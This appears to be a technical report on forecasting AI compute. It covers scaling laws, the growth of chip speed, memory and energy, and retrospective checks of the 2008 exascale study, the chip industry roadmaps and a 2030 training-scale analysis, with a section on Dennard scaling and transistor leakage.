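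The fixed delay also reduces the benefit of better memory. In an earlier Epoch AI model of how companies serve AI models, attainable token speed rises with only the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling bandwidth would then raise token speed by 26%, rather than the 100% implied by the simple floor.

### Ten times the compute

Suppose the developer uses ten times as much compute and keeps 100 tokens per parameter. Since compute (C) is proportional to the product of parameters (N) and tokens (D), N and D each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

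| Metric | Original run | Ten times the compute | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 4.2 million | 42 million | 10-fold |
| Energy | 5.8 GWh | 58 GWh | 10-fold |
| Rental cost | $8.3 million | $83 million | 10-fold |
| Memory to hold the model | 200 GB | 632 GB | 3.2-fold |
| Bandwidth floor per token, eight chips | 7.5 ms | 24 ms | 3.2-fold |
| Loss above the floor E | 0.109 | 0.072 | down by a third |
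| Total loss | 1.93 | 1.89 | down by 2% |

Chip-hours, energy and cost are proportional to one another because each is compute multiplied by a constant. The table leaves out training time and power because the developer can trade one for the other. A run that takes 174 days on 10,000 chips drawing 14 megawatts would take 17 days on 100,000 chips drawing 140 megawatts.

Memory and latency depend on how the developer divides the extra compute, so two forecasters who agree on compute could disagree by a factor of three on memory. If all of the extra compute went into data, the model would stay at 200 gigabytes and 7.5 milliseconds per token, and the loss would fall to about 1.91. But this requires 10¹⁴ tokens, and a developer without that much text would have to repeat some of it. Text helps less each time it is repeated, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a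 version of the loss equation that accounts for this.

If the developer always divides compute in the way that minimises loss, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, and the equation reduces to

L = E + KC^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α + β)

where K is a constant. The corrected constants give a κ of 0.178 and the original ones 0.155. Training for longer than the optimum raises K but leaves κ the same, according to a derivation in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024).

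### Adding time: Lu's efficiency doublings

None of these formulas includes calendar time. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, adds it by asking how much compute a fixed yearly budget of physical resources can deliver. Lu counts compute as the operations that a plain version of the model would need, so better chips, shorter number formats, leaner model designs and better software all count as efficiency gains because they deliver more of this compute per joule.

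If efficiency doubles b times a year, the budget buys 2^(bt) times as much compute in year t as at the start. Adding up all the years, and starting with one year's worth of compute at the initial efficiency, gives

C(t)/C(0) = 1 + (2^(bt) − 1)/(b ln 2)

Raising this ratio to the power −κ gives the excess loss (the loss above the floor E) as a share of its starting value. Without doublings, compute accumulates linearly and the ratio is 1 + t. Lu sets κ at 0.063. The last column below instead uses the exponent from Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

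| Efficiency doubles | Compute after ten years | Excess loss left, κ = 0.063 | Excess loss left, κ = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11-fold | 86% | 65% |
| Every two years | 90-fold | 75% | 45% |
| Every 16 months | 347-fold | 69% | 35% |

The two-year rate is modelled on Moore's law. The 16-month rate is an estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed image-recognition score between 2012 and 2019.

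The choice of exponent matters more here than how fast efficiency doubles. Excess loss falls further in a decade with κ at 0.178 and no efficiency gains than with κ at 0.063 and the fastest doublings. Halving the excess loss takes about 49 times as much compute with the larger exponent and about 60,000 times as much with the smaller one. Lu gives no source for 0.063. It may come from fits that treat the whole loss as a power law with no floor, which tend to give smaller exponents, but Lu applies it to the excess loss alone. Besiroglu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.02 for both α and β, which imply a standard error of roughly 0.01 for κ, so 0.063 is far outside their range.

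That range assumes the equation still holds for much larger models. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how well training runs determine the curve, using four published sets of runs. For each set, they looked for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in a test on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. If efficiency doubles every two years, the 14-fold and 146-fold differences correspond to about 8 and 14 years of gains. Lu's forecast uses a single fixed exponent, so it includes none of this uncertainty.

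Lu's constant budget doesn't match recent years, when spending on AI chips grew quickly. Epoch AI's figures for the chips it tracks add up to $3.8 billion of spending in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, adjusted for inflation. Spending grew about 2.7-fold a year while performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold, so most of the extra compute came from higher spending. Spending growth has slowed, from 2.5-fold over 2024 to 1.6-fold over 2025. If Lu's budget doubled every year for three years and then stayed level, with efficiency doubling every two years, the excess loss after ten years would be 66% of its starting value, compared with 75% under a constant budget.

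Another of Lu's simplifications has the opposite effect. The formula adds up ten years of compute as if all of it went into one model, but developers often train a new model from scratch. If each model can use only one year's compute, with κ at 0.063 and efficiency doubling every two years, 80% of the excess loss remains after ten years. Without the doublings, the excess loss does not fall. This supports Lu's main claim that progress on a fixed budget depends on repeated gains in efficiency, though the percentages are unreliable.

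### What happens when the metrics improve at different speeds

The parts of the chain improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the speed of AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. This is faster than the 1.36-fold annual growth in 16-bit speed, probably because the 1.6-fold figure includes the move to shorter number formats. An older hardware survey reproduced on Longterm Wiki found that memory bandwidth per chip doubled about every four years, which is 1.19-fold growth a year. The table applies these rates to the imaginary run for five years, with the model and the number of chips unchanged.

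| Metric | Yearly factor | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed (training time) | 1.6 | 17 days | 1.7 days |
| Performance per dollar (rental cost) | 1.49 | $8.3 million | $1.1 million |
| Energy efficiency (energy used) | 1.40 | 5.8 GWh | 1.1 GWh |
| Memory bandwidth per chip (floor per token) | 1.19 | 7.5 ms | 3.1 ms |

Energy per run falls about fivefold, but the run takes a tenth of the time, so its power demand nearly doubles, from 14 to 27 megawatts. A forecaster who looked only at energy efficiency might expect the developer to need a smaller grid connection. The energy row is also less certain than it appears, because Epoch AI gives two inconsistent growth rates. One is 40% a year, and the other is a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year and would leave the run using 1.6 gigawatt-hours.

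Epoch AI also finds that the power drawn per dollar spent on AI chips has stayed roughly flat, because energy efficiency and price-performance have improved at similar rates over the longer record. As long as that holds, electricity demand will follow spending on chips, so either can largely be forecast from the other.

The widest gap is between arithmetic and memory, which engineers call the memory wall. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each extra user of the imaginary model adds 2 × 10¹¹ operations and 280 megabytes of cache reads per token, or about 700 operations per byte. On a chip that can do more than 700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, reading a user's cache takes longer than doing that user's arithmetic, so adding users could never keep the arithmetic units fully busy. At the survey's growth rates, with arithmetic speed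 doubling every 2.3 years, chips would pass 700 operations per byte in about seven years. If arithmetic speed grew 1.6-fold a year, they would pass it in three.

*Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing, gives a more recent comparison. From Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, to its Rubin generation, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times faster and memory bandwidth 11 times higher, so arithmetic improved at least five times as much. Some of the arithmetic gain probably comes from shorter number formats. These also shrink the parameters that a chip has to read, so the practical gap is smaller than fivefold.

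Across all the chips in use, however, the gap between computing capacity and memory bandwidth has recently been closing. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's total memory bandwidth for AI was growing 4.1-fold a year and its computing capacity 3.4-fold. Buyers have been choosing chips with more memory per unit of arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 76% more memory, and it had largely replaced the H100 by early 2025. Chip designers can earn more by improving memory when arithmetic units sit idle for lack of data, and a forecast that assumed the gap would follow its earlier trend would have missed this response.

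The shift also helps explain why capacity for agentic inference has grown faster than compute. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, specifies that the measure of compute counts only 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the index of inference capacity also covers memory and communication between chips. The best balance of these resources depends on the use. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic varies widely between chatbots and agents that operate a computer, so a new chip can help one much more than the other.

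Memory capacity alone is an even weaker guide. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) reports that memory per chip rose only about 3% from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra to its Vera Rubin platform, while agentic output per dollar rose by up to 30-fold. Elmeleegy works for Nvidia, and the 30-fold figure is the best case on one benchmark. A large gain is still plausible with little added capacity, because bandwidth nearly tripled and the system can keep caches in cheaper memory until it needs them.

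The price of using a model at a fixed level of capability has fallen fastest of all. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Of that fall of at least 3.3-fold a year, improvements in chip performance per dollar account for a factor of about 1.5, leaving a factor of at least 2.2 for better models, better software and thinner profit margins. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* gives a wider range, a fall of 10 to 100 times within 6 to 18 months.

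Much of this decline comes from changing the model, so it does not carry over to the rest of the chain. A model with 10¹⁰ parameters that matches the imaginary model's abilities needs a tenth of the memory and has a tenth of the bandwidth floor, even on the same chips. But the imaginary model still costs the same to train. Someone who used the inference price trend to forecast training budgets would expect costs to fall far too quickly.

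Users' bills may not fall with the price per token either. According to the same Conffab talk, agentic work takes 20 to 100 turns per task, where a chatbot might need one. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a task grows from one turn to 50 of the same length, the task costs five times as much as before.

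## How have joint projections of computing turned out?

Linking metrics makes a forecast consistent but not necessarily correct. Some joint projections are now old enough to compare, at least partly, with what happened. The most useful cases are a 2008 study of future supercomputers, the chip industry's roadmaps and a 2024 analysis of how large AI training runs could be by 2030.

### The 2008 exascale study

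In 2008 a supercomputer called Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether an "exascale" machine, 1,000 times as capable, was possible by 2015. The computer architect Peter Kogge led a study group from universities, companies and government. Kogge (2009) explains in *Exascale Computing* that the machine had to deliver 10¹⁸ FLOP/s from 500 racks and draw no more than 20 megawatts, which works out to at least 50 billion FLOP/s per watt. Memory capacity, memory bandwidth and network speed were also supposed to grow 1,000-fold.

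The group used industry roadmap projections for transistors, memory and connections to design complete machines. Every calculation, memory access and network link had to share one power budget, which turned separate trends into a joint projection. A "heavyweight" design used successors to ordinary server processors, and a "lightweight" one used many simpler, low-power processors. The engineers created a third design from scratch.

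Projections for the first two designs depended heavily on the energy needed to move data. In an optimistic model, each memory chip and router kept drawing the same power however much data it handled, while in a pessimistic model their power grew in proportion to the processor's peak speed. Kogge expected actual power use to fall between the two, and concluded that these designs would reach exascale in about 2020 at best, with limited memory.

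Each processor chip in the clean-sheet design had 742 cores, with four arithmetic units per core. Each unit performed 1.5 billion operations per second, giving the chip about 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s took about 224,000 chips in 583 racks. Even with aggressive assumptions, the machine needed 67 megawatts, more than three times the 20-megawatt target. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 47 megawatts would cost about $33 million a year.

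In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer test. Kogge and William Dally, who did much of the clean-sheet design and now works at Nvidia, compared Frontier with their old projections in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (2022). The figures below come from that paper or follow from its figures by simple arithmetic.

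| | Clean-sheet design for 2015 | Frontier, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per watt | 14.9 billion | 52.2 billion |
| Power for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 67 MW | 19 MW |
| Compute racks | 583 | 74, much larger |
| Nodes (separate computers on the network) | 224,000 | 9,472 |

Frontier arrived seven years after DARPA's goal and four years after 2018, the date predicted by extending the trend in supercomputer speed. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, the report of a December 2009 workshop, also set 2018 as its target. Kogge's "2020 at best" was closer. The study group was right that power was the main obstacle and that moving data would use more energy than arithmetic. It also correctly expected clock speeds to stay flat, memory chips to be stacked and programs to need nearly a billion operations in progress at once.

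The warning about memory was also correct. Between Roadrunner and Frontier, memory per FLOP/s fell more than tenfold and memory bandwidth per FLOP/s more than threefold. Speed grew about 1,000-fold, while memory grew at most roughly 100-fold and bandwidth at most roughly 350-fold. Kogge and Dally conclude that Frontier met the exascale goal for programs that mostly do arithmetic, but not for those limited by memory or bandwidth.

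The group's biggest mistake was to design the machine around a huge number of small, identical processors. Every node needed network connections, and the switches linking the nodes used a lot of power. Frontier has far fewer nodes, each with one CPU and four GPUs. A GPU applies one instruction to many numbers at once, so each node does much more work and the network needs fewer connections. The group also did not expect that engineers could cool 500-watt chips, and it overestimated how much hardware failures would matter. In a later talk, Oak Ridge's Al Geist recalled the fear that parts might fail faster than the machine could save its work.

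Programming also proved easier than expected. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021), the largest application in 2009 ran about 100,000 operations in parallel, and nobody knew how to manage a billion. Nodes with several powerful GPUs made that feasible.

The forecast of a 20-megawatt shortfall was conditional on current technology trends continuing. Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* quotes the 2008 report as calling those trends "insufficient" for exascale within five to ten years. The government then gave manufacturers the 20-megawatt goal, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory credits the result to years of organisation, several false starts and some lucky advances. The forecast may therefore have helped to change the outcome. Its efficiency estimate was too optimistic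 in the short run, since the efficiency planned for 2015 arrived only in 2018, when Oak Ridge's Summit achieved 14.7 billion FLOP/s per watt.

### The chip industry's roadmaps

Many of the study's inputs came from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which chipmakers and their suppliers compiled from the late 1990s until 2016, when the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced it. An ITRS edition covered about the next 15 years in one large table, with a column for each year and rows for feature size, voltage, clock frequency, power, memory and cost. Companies also used the roadmap as a schedule.

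Physics connects several of those rows. When a circuit switches, it uses energy proportional to its capacitance C and the square of its voltage V. At f cycles per second, its power is

P = CV²f

Smaller features reduce capacitance (C), and lower voltages reduce V², so the roadmap could show much higher frequencies with only a moderate increase in power. Its cost projections had a weaker basis because they mostly extended the industry's historical decline in cost per function. They therefore reflected what customers would expect to pay, whether or not engineers knew how to reach those prices.

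The 2001 edition's figures for 2016 can now be compared with the products of that year:

| | 2001 roadmap for 2016 | Sold or in use in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch (half the spacing between neighbouring lines) | 22 nm | about 18 nm |
| Supply voltage, fast processors | 0.4 volts | 1.0 to 1.2 volts |
| Clock frequency, fast processors | 29 GHz | 4 to 5 GHz |
| Diameter of the largest production wafers | 450 mm | 300 mm |

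Memory features shrank slightly faster than planned, but processor voltage hardly fell. According to Kogge, voltages and clocks levelled off at the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market only about three years after the 2001 edition. At 1.0 to 1.2 volts instead of the projected 0.4, each switch uses about six to nine times as much energy. With the same capacitance and power, the clock has to drop from the projected 29 GHz to between 3 and 5 GHz, close to what manufacturers sold. The match is partly luck, since chipmakers also changed the size and power of their processors, but the voltage error alone is large enough to explain the frequency error.

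Extending the clock trend alone would have produced a much worse forecast. The frequency of Intel's fastest processors grew by about 45% a year during the 1990s, and another 15 years at that rate would have led to several hundred gigahertz. The roadmap's figures imply growth of 21% a year. Linking frequency to power and transistor speed removed most of the error, but the forecast was still too high by a factor of about six.

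A forecaster reading a roadmap today also has to know what its generations, or nodes, measure. Into the 1990s, a node's name roughly matched the size of a feature on the chip. On chips now sold as "3 nm", the closest wires are about 23 nanometres apart from centre to centre. Kogge and Dally point out that wire spacing, rather than transistor size, now largely determines how densely engineers can pack a chip. The IRDS therefore gives physical spacings alongside the commercial node names.

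The Belgian research centre imec published a new roadmap in June 2026. It includes 0.3 nm nodes by 2038 and gives more weight to the size of cells, the standard blocks of transistors and wiring that make up a chip's logic (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). Imec expects chipmakers to be able to stack complementary transistors on top of each other from the 0.7 nm node. The 0.3 nm figure can't be the size of a working feature, because neighbouring silicon atoms are about 0.24 nm apart.

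Treating a node's name as a length would greatly overstate the gain in density. Going from 3 nm in 2022 to 0.3 nm in 2038 would imply a 100-fold gain, or a doubling every 2.4 years. Kogge and Dally expected wire spacing to improve little by 2036, and stacking to provide perhaps an eightfold gain, at high cost and with little energy saving. Cell area is the better metric for a density forecast because it includes both wiring and stacking.

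### Could AI training keep growing until 2030?

In 2024 the largest AI training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that amount was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* tested whether developers could get the resources for such a run, and estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow. It counted chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total speed.

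| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run it allows, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW for one developer | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Minimum time for each step of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A training run needs all four, so the tightest limit determines its maximum size. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit reached, followed by chips.

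The power calculation began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model trained on 16,000 H100s using 27 megawatts of power. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the required power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

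To estimate supply, Epoch AI started with 40 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity and 15% annual growth, which gives about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If one company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into a single training run, the run would get about 8 gigawatts.

The 30-gigawatt figure is sensitive to the assumed growth in total capacity because it is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 10% a year, AI would get about 12 gigawatts, and at 20% it would get about 60. The data limit on compute is uncertain because it depends on the square of the number of available tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 0.3D², so a 50-fold range in available tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute.

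A projection based on the tightest of several limits also depends on how those limits are correlated. If four independent limits each have an 80% chance of allowing a given training run, the chance that all four allow it is only 41%. If the limits rise and fall together, the chance is closer to 80%. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production. It based this figure on a judgment that large investments in chips would come with large investments in power, rather than on past data.

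### The 2030 analysis after two years

Some of these inputs can already be checked, though the later data do not always use the same definitions.

| Input | 2024 analysis | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power of chips sold | 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Power for AI in the US | 3 GW in 2023, 30 GW in 2030 | about 22 GW for chips sold through 2025 |
| Largest single campus | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | 1.1 GW by mid-2026 |
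| Largest training run, September 2026 | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP if on trend | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The first row combines the assumed growth in the number of chips, 30% to 100% a year, with a 44% yearly gain in speed per chip. Actual growth is slightly above the middle of the combined range. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. The 2024 analysis estimated that the world would need close to 100 million for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027.

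The power forecast was much too low. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the US has received 72% of AI computing power since 2022, so its share would be about 22 gigawatts. Some of those chips were not yet installed, and few run at full power all the time. Even so, the US seems to have come close to the forecast for 2030 about five years early. The 2024 analysis deliberately used cautious forecasts from electricity companies and independent analysts.

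Epoch AI assumed that a single training run could use 26% of US AI capacity, which was too high an estimate of what one developer would control. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute for all its activities, or 14% to 21% of the US total if all of it was in the US. But total capacity grew so quickly that a smaller share may be enough to supply the projected 8 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects more than 10 in 2027, which would pass that level about three years early.

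Data-centre construction is also ahead of the forecast. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November, the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had reached 1.5 million H100 equivalents. At that rate, the record would reach 6 million in January 2028, but the largest site Epoch AI expects by then, Meta's Hyperion, has a planned capacity of 3.7 million. Current plans therefore suggest that growth will slow, unless developers expand them.

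Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model. The estimate, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is almost exactly the level compute would have reached by growing fourfold a year from 2024. The match depends on that one estimate, and about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure. Growth has been uneven. The record less than doubled in the 14 months after Grok 4's release.

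Physical limits do not explain that slower growth. If its chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, Colossus 2 could do the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra in about 18 days. In nine months, it could complete a run 15 times as large. Developers seem to have other uses for their chips, or to expect too little benefit from a bigger run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A reply notes that these models may not include the company's largest.

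The 2024 analysis did not address whether companies would pay for such growth. Money now looks like a tighter limit than it did then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of five large cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. If they started with 20% and grew a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, Epoch AI estimates that fourfold yearly growth would require the world's AI investment to more than double every year.

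Epoch AI's September 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, still found continued growth feasible, but listed a change in investor sentiment among the main reasons it might stop. Moving data inside a cluster could also limit growth. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that this would start to restrict training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 figure, unless developers could process much more text in each training step. GPT-6 Astra's training used only about a twentieth of that compute, so it does not test this limit.

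### Which errors did joint projection catch?

The exascale study found that future machines would need too much power, a problem that the trend in supercomputer speed did not show. A forecaster could also have extrapolated energy efficiency alone. Exascale at 20 megawatts required roughly a 100-fold gain in efficiency over Roadrunner. This would have taken until about 2018 at Koomey's original doubling time, and until about 2025 at the slower rate since 2000. The single trend was therefore useful only to someone who had noticed the slowdown. The joint study also showed where the energy went and that memory would fall behind.

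The exascale study and the 2001 roadmap also had errors that spread through the whole projection. The roadmap's voltage assumption made both its frequency and energy figures wrong. In the exascale study, the choice of small processors increased the number of nodes, the size of the network and the power consumption. Checking the metrics against one another would not have exposed either mistake, because the metrics in each projection depended on the same assumption.

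Errors affect the result of Epoch AI's model differently because only the tightest limit determines it. If the latency limit is wrong by a factor of two, the result hardly changes. The largest possible run grows roughly in proportion to available power until chips become the tightest limit, which happens after about a fourfold increase with the 2024 central estimates. Omitting a limit, such as money, can make the result too high even if the other limits are accurate.

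For training compute, the joint model has not yet proved more accurate than the single trend, since fourfold annual growth alone also predicted the size of GPT-6 Astra. The joint model does give forecasters more to check before 2030. Compute now has to grow about 3.5-fold a year for a training run to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that such a run would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, about 13 times the capacity of Colossus 2.

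## What do models of how chips and neural networks work predict?

The 2001 chip roadmap greatly overestimated clock speeds because it assumed voltages would keep falling. That assumption came from a 1974 model of the transistor, and the engineers who developed it had already measured the effect that would stop the fall. A model like this derives a trend from how a device works, so forecasters can use it to find a reason for the trend to end while the trend is still continuing. Researchers have since used the same approach to estimate how fast and efficient chips can become, how large a training run can be, and how quickly loss falls with more data.

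### Dennard scaling

Each transistor on a chip is a switch. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow through a channel in the silicon beneath it. A thin layer of insulator separates the gate from the channel. If engineers shorten the channel and change nothing else, the gate loses control of the current. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) gave a rule that avoids this. Engineers divide every voltage and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor κ, and multiply the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same at every point, and the small transistor works like the large one.

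The other properties follow by arithmetic. Current falls by a factor of κ. Capacitance, the charge the gate holds per volt, also falls by a factor of κ because it is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Multiply by | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 1 ÷ length² | κ² | 2.0 |
| Delay | capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 1/κ | 0.71 |
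| Power per transistor | voltage × current | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switch | capacitance × voltage² | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per unit area | power per transistor × transistors per unit area | 1 | 1.0 |

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors at two sizes, one five times smaller than the other (κ = 5). When they plotted the small transistor's current and voltage on axes shrunk fivefold, the curves closely matched those of the large one. More accurate measurements showed a minor departure from the rule, with charge moving about 10% less easily in the small devices.

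A typical new generation of chips had a κ of about 1.4, so one mechanism explained why each generation had twice as many transistors in the same area, ran faster and used less energy per operation, all without extra cooling. The rule also gives roughly the right rate of improvement in energy efficiency. Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports that generations arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that. The rule therefore implies that energy per switch halved every 2.1 years at first and every 1.4 years later. Koomey's doubling time of 1.57 years for computations per joule lies between the two, although his record begins with vacuum tubes, which the rule does not cover.

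Real chips followed the rule only loosely. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Features shrank about fourfold over that period. With the voltage fixed and the clock rising in proportion to κ, power per unit area grows as κ², or 16-fold for a fourfold shrink. Power density kept rising even after voltages began to fall.

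Clock speeds also grew faster than the rule predicted. A 40% gain per generation is 12% to 18% a year, but Intel's fastest processors gained about 45% a year in the 1990s. Designers got the rest by splitting instructions into shorter steps and letting chips run hotter, and neither could go on for long. Someone who compared the trend with its supposed cause would have had reason to doubt that the trend would last, several years before it broke.

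### Leakage and the voltage floor

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. Below the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops. How steeply it falls depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. At room temperature, the current falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts.

Suppose a transistor's threshold voltage is 0.4 volts. One generation of scaling lowers it to 0.29 volts and raises the leakage about 80-fold, while the power used for switching halves. Designers can instead keep the threshold at 0.4 volts and lower only the supply voltage, but then the supply is only slightly above the threshold and the transistor switches slowly. Supply voltages therefore levelled off at around 1 volt in the mid-2000s. From then on, a 40% faster clock in each generation would have doubled the heat per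 unit area each time.

Dennard and colleagues reported in 1974 that leakage behaviour "does not scale as desired". Dividing the chip's absolute temperature by the same factor κ would have fixed this, but with κ = 5 the chip would have to run at about −213 °C, and the rule for current would no longer have held. They decided that designers would have to accept the problem. They were mainly worried about memory chips, which lose stored charge through leakage, so reading the remark as a forecast about processors takes some hindsight. They identified the right reason for the break thirty years before it happened, but did not predict when it would come.

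A forecaster could have estimated when clock speeds would stop rising by tracking leakage power, although the clock-speed trend itself showed no sign of a limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. Leakage therefore grew about eightfold, relative to switching power, each time feature size halved. At that rate, one more halving would have brought it to about 80% of switching power.

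The leakage trend then misled forecasters too. In the early 2000s, the industry roadmap projected that leakage would consume most of a processor's power by the end of the decade, but Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement of less than 2%. In the 2010s, chipmakers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current much more completely. By Ho and colleagues' figures, the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 would waste about 520 watts of the chip's 700-watt budget with the older design's leakage, but waste about a hundredth of a watt with FinFETs. Forecasters could correctly tell from the physics that the old design was reaching its limits, but not what engineers would replace it with.

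### Slower clocks, more transistors

Clock speeds stalled in 2003 and 2004. Flamm wrote in 2017 that Intel's fastest processor had run at 4 gigahertz until recently. The voltage problem did not stop chipmakers from printing smaller transistors, and by Intel's figures the area of a transistor shrank about 15-fold between 2004 and 2014. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would have melted. That is plausible for the earlier decades. Since then, counts have kept rising because designers hold clock speeds down and switch off parts of the chip.

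They used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. This helps only if software can divide its work. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of the program's work runs in parallel, 16 cores make the program 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Flamm's benchmark data show the effect. On integer tests that run one program at a time, the performance of Intel desktop processors grew 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, about 33% a year until 2004, and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Over ten years, growth of 58% a year would multiply performance by 97, while growth of 17% a year would multiply it by less than five.

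Heat also limits how many cores can work at once. Even if voltage and clock speed stay fixed, power per unit area rises by a factor of κ in each generation. With a fixed power budget, the area of a chip that can run at full speed therefore falls to about 71% of its previous value after one generation and to half after two. Flamm cites a projection that up to half of a chip's cores might have to stay off by 2018. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon.

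### How fast can a GPU become?

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 model by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, estimates a ceiling on speed from the size of transistors and the number of cores. They fitted this equation to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

The speed is for 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out tensor cores, the units that modern GPUs use for the matrix multiplications in AI. The equation works fairly well outside its data. For the H100, which has 16,896 cores and is made with a 4-nanometre process, it gives 5.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, compared with the specified 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

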